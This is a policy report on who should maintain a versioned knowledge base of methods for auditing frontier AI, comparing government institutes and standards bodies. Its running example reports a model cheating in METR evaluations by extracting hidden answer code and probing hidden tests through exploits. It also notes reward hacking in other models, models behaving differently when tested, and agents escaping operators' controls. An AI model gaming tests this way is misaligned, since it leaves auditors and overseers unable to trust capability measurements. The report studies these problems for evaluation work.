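# Who should maintain a living knowledge base for AI audits

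## What a living AI audit knowledge base is and what its maintainer does

In an AI audit, a third party checks an AI developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, often using evidence that the public cannot see. Auditors of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, need to know how to test them, what to ask the developer for and which results to distrust. A living knowledge base is a shared record of guidance on these questions, kept in numbered versions and revised when the evidence changes rather than on a fixed multi-year cycle. Its maintainer is the institution that decides what to add, change and remove. Candidates include government AI institutes, standards bodies, professional associations, nonprofit evaluators, consortia of developers and a purpose-built audit standards board.

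Auditing is much older than AI, and its older forms depend on records of this kind. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) describe an audit in any field as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation. Citing the accounting scholar Michael Power, they write that auditors need a knowledge base that institutions accept, and they list the lack of standard tools and metrics as one obstacle to auditing AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that auditors of frontier developers also need deep access to non-public information. A model evaluation is narrower than an audit because it measures a particular property of a model, such as its skill at hacking. Auditors use these evaluations as evidence, so a fault in an evaluation becomes a fault in the audit.

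### What the record contains

Test procedures set out how to run a test so that a second auditor would get a comparable result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which joins institutes from nine countries and the European Union, has written several. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) includes one for elicitation, the work of adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. The evaluator splits the test questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score alone. Tuning on the questions used for the score risks overstating the model's ability. The percentages are a rule of thumb, since the number of questions usually matters more than the share.

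Evidence requirements set out what the auditor must obtain and keep. For an automated test, NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code and all settings. Without these, nobody can later work out what a score meant. An audit of a frontier developer would need more, such as the model's raw reasoning text or the developer's records of internal incidents.

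A third part of the record lists known ways that tests mislead. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes three that arise when an evaluator of agents (AI systems that use tools and act over many steps) reports only pass or fail. Shortcuts and flaws in the test can raise or lower the score, the score may not predict usefulness in real work, and a pass can hide a dangerous action the agent took along the way. NAAIMES adds that a model may have seen the questions in training, or may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests it is being tested. Evaluators may also run the same test under different conditions. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran a popular coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation set no clear preference,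 so NIST learned of the difference by reading transcripts that the others had posted.

Reporting templates specify what an audit report must disclose. Members of NAAIMES agree that templates help others repeat and check a result, but they have not agreed how flexible the templates should be, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute.

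Independence rules cover the auditor's money, personal ties and working terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes AEF-1, a voluntary set of rules that some evaluators have adopted, which covers test conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, disclosed under AEF-1 that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days for an evaluation before release, but that it received four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Such disclosures let readers give less weight to results from limited testing, but they don't secure more time for later evaluations.

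### Where the pieces are now

Some of these materials exist, but they are spread across many groups. NAAIMES gives guidance only on automated tests that someone else has already built. It leaves out red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards), studies of how much a model helps a human user, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It refers readers to NIST, the nonprofit evaluator METR and two academic papers for guidance on agents, and to the research institute RAND for studies of human users.

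NIST has at least two drafts of its own in progress. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces the draft AI 800-2, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". A second draft, AI 200-2, gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments. Its comment period closes on 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

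None of these publishers claims to have a complete collection. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), NAAIMES presents its document as a complement to NIST's, and its members intend to write further guidance, with agents as a priority. Another body may be assembling a fuller collection, but no institution appears to have publicly taken on the task. Auditors therefore have to find the documents themselves, judge which are current and resolve the conflicts between them.

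### A test with three results

One such conflict concerns a model that cheats. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators give the model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and launch six runs of each. They then fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length, and find the length at which that chance is 50%.

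In June 2026, METR (2026) applied this method to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The time-horizon estimate depended on how METR treated runs with cheating.

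| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, and the top of the middle interval is over five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals, so its conclusion about risk did not depend on the time horizon.

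Each way of handling a run in which the model cheated is defensible but flawed. Scoring the run as a failure denies the model credit for a dishonest solution, but may hide an ability that the model had and did not need to use. Scoring it as a success measures what the model can achieve by any means rather than its skill at the task. Discarding the run avoids counting it either way, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. If a model cheats mainly on tasks that are hard to solve honestly, discarding those runs will also make it look more capable than it is.

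Published guidance differs on how to score runs in which a model cheated. NIST suggests that evaluators may discard these runs when violations are rare, and should consider a scoring system that fails them automatically when violations are common. METR's standard rule is to fail every such run. NAAIMES lists ways to prevent and detect cheating but sets no rule for scoring a run after a reviewer has caught it.

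The organisations also define cheating differently. METR looks for exploited bugs and disallowed strategies. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts actions that fall outside a task's scope or break its explicit rules. NIST asks whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, whatever the instructions said. For example, in one set of hacking tasks, NIST forgot to tell models that they must use a particular vulnerability. A model that crashed the target by a cruder method would have broken no written rule but still defeated the purpose of the test.

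Evaluators knew about this problem before 2026. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described the same behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and judged it a general phenomenon. In late 2025 NIST called on evaluators to standardise how they find and prevent it. AISI has since reported that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The evaluators shared what they learned about detection, but nobody was responsible for choosing one scoring rule and telling every auditor to use it.

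### From a reported fault to a new version

METR already does a small version of the maintainer's work for its own measure, and other evaluators have worked out how to do parts of the rest. The maintainer of a shared knowledge base would have to combine these practices into one routine.

The routine starts when someone, such as an auditor, academic or developer, reports that a method fails. The report needs to name the method and version, describe the failure and include the logs. The maintainer records the date, looks for duplicates and estimates how many audits rely on the method. In the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, the report would be short, describing one set of runs that gave incompatible answers under three scoring rules. Developers will often be the first to see a fault, and they have an interest in which faults get attention, so the maintainer should publish who reported each one.

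It must then check the report. Sometimes old logs are enough. NIST recounts that users of the SWE-bench coding benchmark found that agents could look up future fixes in a project's stored history, then went back through the logs on the public leaderboard to see which results the loophole had affected. In other cases the maintainer has to choose which transcripts to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends, among others, successful runs with suspiciously few steps and cases where a model solved hard tasks while failing easy ones. When METR investigated o3, it began with unusually high scores, then read every run in the affected task families and found many more attempts to cheat, because a lot of them had failed and so had not produced high scores. Starting from high scores does not work on tests that give only a pass or a fail. Automated monitors help when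 there are many transcripts to check, but AISI treats the counts from its own monitor as a lower bound and reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result.

The maintainer then has to make a decision that depends on more than technique. An auditor checking whether a model is below a danger threshold should worry most about an estimate that is too low, while a customer checking whether the model can do a job should worry most about one that is too high. A sensible entry might make failure the standard score, require auditors to report all three figures, and forbid a headline number when the three are too far apart. Other experts would write the entry differently. The maintainer has to pick one version, explain why, and record the objections so that a later reviewer can tell whether new evidence has answered them.

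The maintainer then publishes the decision with a version number and a date. NAAIMES recommends a numbering scheme for test code that would also suit guidance. The first number changes for a significant redesign, the second for additions and adjustments, and the third for corrections of errors. A new scoring rule would change the first number. METR shows two versions of its time horizon on one page, along with a dated log. In the entry for 3 March 2026, METR says in one line that it had corrected a mistake affecting its measurements. The maintainer of a shared record would also have to tell auditors which earlier results a change affects, and directly notify anyone in the middle of an audit.

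The maintainer withdraws the old version as a separate step, marking it unfit for new audits but keeping it readable because old reports can't be understood without it. The maintainer must also decide whether finished audits stand, need a new score or lapse. This decision will probably meet the most resistance, because a developer with a favourable result under the old rule has a strong incentive to defend it.

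Some material cannot be made public. Models may learn published test answers in training, which is why NIST suggests that benchmark makers consider sharing solutions only on request. According to AISI's summary, the Canadian AI safety institute argues for openness about methods combined with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would hold back chemical, biological and cyber test data and details of how to break a model's safeguards. This material would go into a restricted annex, open only to vetted readers. In the running example, the scoring rule would be public, and the exact exploit that exposed the hidden tests would go into the annex. The maintainer decides who may read the annex, and so has some power over who can work as an auditor.

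### Maintainer, auditor, accreditor and regulator

The maintainer writes the rule for scoring runs that involve cheating. An auditor applies the rule to a particular model and signs the report. An accreditor decides whether that auditor is competent and independent enough to do so, and a regulator can compel a developer to undergo the audit or act on its findings. One institution may hold several of these roles, but an EU law already divides some of them. Verma and colleagues describe how member states designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess certain high-risk AI systems against requirements that the bodies did not write.

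In June 2026 METR chose the scoring rule, applied it and judged what the result meant. That is natural for a research group working on its own measure, and METR published the alternatives. Combining these roles becomes riskier once many auditors compete for work, because an auditor that also writes the rules can favour methods that it finds cheap or that its clients prefer. The case for or against each candidate therefore includes whether the maintainer should also audit, which is a separate question from who should carry out any given audit.

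### Criteria for choosing a maintainer

This report compares the candidates on four criteria. One is stable funding, which means that the maintainer can count on enough money to keep skilled staff and revise the record for years, even if any one payer dislikes its latest decision.

Technical access means that the maintainer can obtain the models, logs and settings needed to check whether a method works, including material that developers keep private. For example, OpenAI gave METR GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model as well as the final one.

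Independence from developers means that no company whose models the auditors test can fund or staff the maintainer or veto its decisions. The same evaluation shows how a veto can arise, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but it also warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

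Resistance to capture is an institution's ability to stay independent over time. In industry capture, its decisions gradually come to favour the companies it is meant to check, and in political capture, the government of the day. An institution that starts out independent can still be captured, so this criterion covers its rules for appointments, objections and removal.

Any maintainer must be able to revise the knowledge base quickly, however well it meets the other four conditions. Dave Kasten of the evaluation group Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. METR made seventeen dated entries in its log between March 2025 and May 2026, most of them for new models. If a maintainer took a year to decide how to score a run in which the model cheated, auditors would have to improvise for every release in the meantime.

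## Government AI institutes as maintainers

Much of the guidance now available to auditors comes from governments. NIST drafted guidance on benchmark testing, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published work on catching models that cheat, and the institutes in NAAIMES, the network that links AISI with its counterparts, agreed on a common guide to automated tests. A government institute could therefore extend its existing work to maintain the whole knowledge base. The main candidates are AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and the European Union's AI Office. They could also maintain it jointly through NAAIMES.

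### Why a public body

A government institute is funded by taxes, so a developer can't withdraw its funding after an unwelcome revision. It also has a public mandate, so when it withdraws a test method that a developer likes, it can cite public safety as its reason and answer to a legislature for the decision. A private maintainer would first have to persuade people that it had any standing to decide.

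A public body is also well placed to learn from everyone's audits. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reports that public bodies in aviation and the life sciences used their continuing access to company information to write more standardised guidelines, which then let private auditors take over some of the work. Private organisations may have no incentive to share what they learn from inside access. Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' climate research and the auditors who withheld information in the Enron scandal as examples. A maintainer that could read logs from many audits would see whether a fault lay in one model or in the audit method.

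The restricted annex also suits a government, because governments already have security clearances, secure buildings and penalties for leaks. NIST has some practice in withholding test material, having launched a platform in July 2026 that grades models on data kept from the public (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security, where much of the test material would belong in an annex.

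Some institutes have already obtained models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive each company's major new models before and after release. In October 2026, CAISI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST says the practices draw on CAISI's experience of running secure tests on frontier models and their safeguards.

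The October document defines "control incident" and "near-miss," so an auditor can ask two developers for the same incident records and compare the answers. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight of the agent or the operator's limits on its task. If an attacker tricks the agent with a hidden instruction, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it does not count as a control incident, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

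### Three institutes with different powers

AISI is the best funded of the national institutes for which a comparison exists. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. AISI is part of the UK's science and technology department and has no statute of its own, so it needs developers' consent to test unreleased models. Its work on cheating shows the value of having one body test many models, because an auditor who knows the problem is general can plan for it instead of treating it as one company's defect.

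CAISI's funding is a small part of NIST's budget. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the US House of Representatives write that Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion in the previous year. Of this, $55 million was for AI research and measurement, including the $10 million for CAISI. The centre can draw on the rest of NIST, which has long experience of measurement in other fields.

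NIST also runs a consortium through which outsiders contribute to its AI work. Any organisation with relevant expertise, data, products or models may apply, and members sign a research agreement with NIST. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* lists six areas of work as of July 2026. One group collects gaps and open questions in evaluation methods, another writes templates for documenting models and tests, and a third prepares "zero drafts", early texts that NIST passes to standards bodies. By October, another group working on the capabilities and containment of agents had commented on the incident practices. A maintainer could use the same arrangement to collect reports of faulty methods and check them with specialists.

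The consortium's publicity rules would need to change first. Members may describe their participation only in a fixed paragraph that NIST supplies, and they must send NIST the draft of any outside article for clearance. These rules make sense for a research partnership that doesn't want companies to advertise a government endorsement. But auditors need to see objections to NIST's choices, and a member who thought NIST had chosen a bad scoring rule would need its permission to explain why in public.

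The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has legal power that the other two lack. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, require access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses. The Office also oversaw a code of practice, published in 2025, on how providers of the most capable models should evaluate them and when they should bring in outside evaluators. But being a regulator makes it harder for the Office to maintain the knowledge base. A developer that reports a fault in a test might give its regulator evidence about its own past results, and companies may treat each technical correction as a change in the law.

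### What nine other industries suggest

Stein and colleagues studied who audits what in nine existing regimes. Eight are American and cover civil aircraft, radio devices, company accounts, securities, medical software, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's system for auditing large online platforms.

They rated each industry low, medium or high on seven conditions, using rough proxies. For example, they used salaries to estimate how rare the skills needed for an audit were, and the length of formal standards and the share of standards still in development to estimate how uncertain the risks were. They then ranked the industries and compared the ranking with the role public bodies played in developing audits, collecting evidence, judging it and checking the auditors.

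Public bodies were more involved in audits when outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were poorly understood, checking a company's claims was expensive, or an audit exposed sensitive information. They were also more involved in industries with a few large firms. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in every step. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in tests of critical risks that need deep access to a model, while private auditors under public oversight could handle most checks of a company's governance.

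This evidence only partly supports a government maintainer. Stein and colleagues describe which arrangements exist in the nine regimes, and they assume that an audit regime works well when the auditor's strengths match the demands of the industry. They did not measure whether any of the regimes worked. An industry may have heavy public involvement because of a past accident or a political bargain, and its audits may still be poor.

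The study also concerns who should audit, not who should maintain the methods. Of the steps it covers, developing the audit is closest to the maintainer's work. Stein and colleagues expect every kind of auditor to contribute to that step, as every kind already does in nuclear cybersecurity, one of the most critical cases. However, they recommend that government institutes review others' audits and point to best practices, which is a good part of a maintainer's job. The comparison therefore supports public leadership on the most dangerous and secret material, but gives less reason to put the rest of the record under government control.

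### What the network has agreed

No single government would control a knowledge base that NAAIMES kept. The network dates from November 2024, and the UK is its coordinator for 2026. In February 2026 AISI listed eight points on which members agreed:

- An evaluator should decide what a test is for before designing it.
- Reports should explain methods and choices so that others can repeat the work.
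- A test should measure either a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, depending on the purpose.
- Evaluators should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
- Reports should describe each evaluation separately.
- A non-specialist should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should include estimates of uncertainty and should hold beyond the test itself.
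- Evaluators should consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

These principles are sensible, but an auditor would still have to turn them into procedures. Members had not settled whether an evaluation must start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test first when money and time are short, how to test a complete AI system with its tools and software rather than the model alone, or what evaluators should share.

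Individual members have since taken up some of these questions. France's institute recommends that an evaluator with limited resources first ask which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those show a signal. Singapore's institute proposes realistic test environments and measures that cover both a system's result and how the system reached it. AISI presents these as the members' own papers, so an auditor can use them but can't cite them as the network's common position.

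The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, about twenty months after it was founded. A new group needs time to organise, so later revisions may come faster. But governments negotiate the text, and several of them host AI companies or hope to attract them. A shared maintainer would need a small permanent staff with authority to correct errors between meetings, and a rule for settling disagreements between members.

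### Access that developers can refuse

In the United States, access to unreleased models depends on developers' consent. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover other frontier developers or require anyone to publish the results. A developer that expects a bad result can delay access, offer a limited version or refuse. A method might then look sound because the maintainer had tried it only on models from cooperative companies.

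Governments can encourage developers to cooperate. They are large customers, and NIST says CAISI has an agreement to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. They also have powers over developers that a private body lacks. For example, the US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company may choose to show officials a model early to avoid intervention later, though this pressure can also make it careful about what it volunteers.

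A maintainer can do part of the work without anyone's permission. Stein and colleagues suggest developing audits on open models and then applying them to closed ones. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are open. Many test procedures can be developed on open models, but the maintainer will learn of faults that first appear in a closed model only if the developer or an auditor reports them.

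### Small budgets and expensive staff

AI developers can pay skilled evaluators much more than a government department usually can. CAISI is limited as much by its total budget as by its pay scale. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for forty people and leave nothing for computing. The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny" and reports that it has lost staff.

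Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States could need hundreds of people. They based this on scaling the staff of other regulators to the size of the AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. Scaling from the 40 staff in nuclear cybersecurity gives 1,250 to 2,000 people, and scaling from the 1,200 in medical devices gives 100 to 200. These estimates, which Stein and colleagues call rough, are for a body that carries out audits. A maintainer that left the audits to others would need far fewer people, but they would have to be skilled enough to find faults in the work of well-paid specialists.

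Some of these specialists could work for the maintainer without joining the civil service. Stein and colleagues propose a pool of approved experts from universities and companies whom a public body could call on when work increases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests giving some assessments to federally funded research centres, which already have technical staff, secure facilities and government contracts. These contracts restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on developers' money. Experts on loan from companies would have more recent knowledge, but also conflicts of interest through their employers.

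More public money is possible but not assured. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026). In June a bipartisan discussion draft proposed $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions. But the administration's budget proposal for 2027 included cuts to NIST, MeriTalk reported, and in November the Associated Press still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million. A maintainer that might receive ten times its budget or face a cut will find it hard to hire people for multi-year posts.

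### A new government and a new mission

Political capture is a larger problem, because the government that protects a maintainer from developers can also direct it. The Biden administration, for example, set up the US centre as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the Commerce Department under President Trump renamed it and gave it a new mission. In a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would now evaluate and "enhance" American innovation, and examine foreign systems for their effects on US interests.

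By March 2026, NIST listed five areas of focus for CAISI: adoption of AI in the US economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. None refers to checking developers' claims. A maintainer with these priorities would have good reason to work on security tests and comparisons with Chinese models, but less reason to work on questions such as what makes an auditor independent of an American developer.

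This first change affected the name more than the technical work. After 2025, NIST still published on agents that cheat in tests and drafted guidance on benchmark evaluations. Measurement methods can serve several political aims, since officials need to know what a technology can do whether they want to promote it or restrain it. Political changes are more likely to affect the choice of what to measure.

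A larger shift came on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The agencies must consult NIST about the overall work, but the order does not list NIST among those the NSA director consults when designating a model.

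Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Trump was due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* adds that industry representatives had argued against a longer review window because it would slow product releases.

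The order has mixed implications for a shared knowledge base. It shows that a government can quickly assign people with clearances to a dangerous subject and ask developers for early access. But security agencies now lead a classified process for the most sensitive US cyber tests, outside the institute that publishes evaluation guidance. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but nothing obliges them to tell an outside auditor how a test failed or why they changed it. The order does not distinguish material for a restricted annex from reasoning that could be public.

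The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It wants independent research centres to assess models and cleared agencies to make the final decision, and it asks NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems makes those systems attractive targets. Any institution that held a restricted annex would face the same risk.

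CAISI became less stable during 2026. The Associated Press reports that the centre's director was dismissed within days of being hired in April, and that the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also been acting head of the centre. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report in The Information. The Associated Press later cited two unnamed former officials who said staff had been asked to report there informally.

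Those reports rest partly on anonymous sources, and there is an innocent explanation for the move. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some people told the Associated Press that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The October incident practices also show that the centre can still publish guidance. But a report on a named model, unlike general advice, may embarrass the model's developer or an administration that supports the industry. A maintainer has to publish enough reports on named models for auditors to judge whether a revision is justified.

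A president can directly edit a record kept inside the executive branch, even its vocabulary. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, on 29 September Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in reports, websites and policy documents, but did not require them to revise historical documents. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The October practices define an "SI control incident", while the international network still writes about AI. The change in wording does little harm to the science.

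Supporters of a government maintainer have two good replies. Anyone may copy a public, versioned record, so a new administration could stop work on it without erasing what auditors had already learned. And if several governments maintained the record jointly, the others could continue when one lost interest. But copies go out of date, and governments' priorities can shift together. The UK institute and the international network have also dropped "safety" from their names. A law that fixed the maintainer's duties and required it to publish its reasons would give firmer protection. A bill posted on the U.S. House of Representatives website would add CAISI to an existing AI statute, though Congress could amend that law later.

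If CAISI had maintained the knowledge base in June 2026, it could have asked OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol's logs, compared them with runs from other developers' models, and told auditors how to report the three conflicting time horizons. It could have used NIST's existing advice on runs with cheating as a first draft of that guidance. But by August CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on particular systems, so auditors might have received the guidance without the evidence behind it.

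## Standards bodies as maintainers

A new government has much less control over an international standards body than over a national institute, which it can redirect within months. Two of the largest international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are federations of national members and run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write the standards that support EU law, including the AI Act. Either pair could maintain the knowledge base as a family of standards, with a committee of experts deciding what to add, change and withdraw.

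### Procedure, membership and legal standing

ISO and IEC already have rules for the decisions a maintainer would face: who may propose a text, who votes on it, how to handle objections and when to withdraw it. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 University of Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi, found that these procedures give the bodies a generally strong reputation among governments and companies. A new maintainer would probably need years to earn the same trust.

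Broad membership gives some protection against political capture. SC 42 has 45 participating countries, each with one vote, and 25 observers. An American administration that changed its mind about AI could change at most one of the 45 votes. It might not control even that vote, because INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, represents the United States.

A standard can also gain a legal status that ordinary guidance lacks, because governments often cite standards in legislation. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard (one that the European Commission requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, although a country may depart from a standard that would not serve its legitimate aims. If an audit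 method had this status, a developer selling in twenty countries might satisfy most of them with one audit.

Standards bodies are also hard to defund. They collect membership fees and sell documents, and some sell certification and training as well. No single payer can shut one down after an unwelcome decision, whereas CAISI depends on one allocation from Congress.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

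ISO and IEC define a standard as a document that a recognised body approves after its members reach consensus. The committee must try to resolve serious objections, but it can go ahead without unanimity.

A project begins when someone, usually a national member, proposes it and the committee's participating countries vote to take it up. Experts in a working group write a draft, and the committee comments on it, sometimes in several rounds. Once the text has enough support, all national members receive an enquiry draft and have twelve weeks to vote and comment. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A final draft may then go to an eight-week vote before publication. Roberts and Ziosi say the whole process takes 18, 24 or 36 months.

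After publication, the committee reviews the standard at least every five years and decides whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. The committee can start a review earlier or amend part of the text, but an amendment also needs drafts and votes. These rules suit a maintainer in one respect, because withdrawing a standard takes a formal decision that users can look up. But the timetable doesn't require a committee to act when an evaluator finds that a test has stopped working.

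### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and internal checks through which an organisation governs its AI. Roberts and Ziosi list Anthropic among its early users, but their interviewees described such uptake as an exception among international AI standards.

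ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation is run but not what its models can do. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* likewise distinguishes certifying an organisation's governance from testing a system's performance. If a certified developer trained a model that cheats in tests, an auditor working from the standard would check whether the developer had a process for noticing the problem, assigning it to someone and correcting it. The auditor would not learn from the standard how to score the runs in which the model cheated.

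ISO/IEC 42006, which followed in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. According to City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard*, hundreds of UK firms offer AI assurance services, many of them AI developers, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) presented the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. The standard's requirements overlap with the independence rules that a knowledge base needs. But they cover only audits of management systems, so they don't apply to an evaluator that measures a frontier model's hacking skill. Auditors would still need to get test procedures, a list of known faults in tests and most of the evidence requirements elsewhere.

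BSI is a standards body that also sells assessments. It offers certification against ISO/IEC 42001, and in October 2026 it launched three more assessment schemes. One tests applications built on large language models for correct answers, factual consistency and toxicity. BSI is also seeking designation as a notified body under the AI Act. Selling assessments gives BSI a steady income, but also a reason to favour methods it can sell. International committees limit BSI's influence over ISO texts, but there would be no such check on a knowledge base that BSI maintained alone.

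### Late standards for the AI Act

The EU has already tried making a law, the AI Act, depend on standards bodies. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. The EU published the Act in July 2024, and most of its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were to apply from 2 August 2026.

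Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) said the lack of finished standards and official guidance was making the August date unrealistic for many businesses. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU then postponed the rules to allow more time for the standards. Obligations for listed uses such as employment and law enforcement moved to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, shows seven years between the Commission's proposal and the law's full effect.

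The first harmonised standard appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced it on 19 October, about 41 months after requesting the work.

EN 18286 is a quality management standard. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), providers of high-risk systems who follow it are presumed to meet Article 17 of the EU AI Act. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how an organisation is run rather than how to test a model.

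Some causes of the delay would not apply to a knowledge base. The committee had to write standards for a law whose text was still changing, and companies had more reason to contest each clause because the standards carry legal weight. But that legal weight is also one of the main arguments for choosing a standards body, and when a law relies on a maintainer's text, finishing the text late can delay the law.

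Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) reports that a European standard takes about six years on average and that the European Commission proposes to cut this to four. Under the proposal, companies could use some interim results to show conformity before a standard is finished, and other standards organisations could contribute in urgent or very specialised fields. Parliament and the Council still have to approve the plan. Early use of interim results would probably matter more to auditors than the shorter average time.

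### Release cycles and revision cycles

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that between February 2024 and June 2026, the median model to top its capability index stayed there for about seven weeks. Dividing the length of each standards process by seven weeks roughly estimates how many times the leading model might change before the process ends.

| Process | Time | Approximate changes of leader |
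|---|---|---|
| ISO standard, shortest time | 18 months | 11 |
| ISO standard, middle time | 24 months | 15 |
| ISO standard, longest time | 36 months | 22 |
| First AI Act standard, from request to Official Journal | about 41 months | 25 |
| European standard, proposed average | 4 years | 30 |
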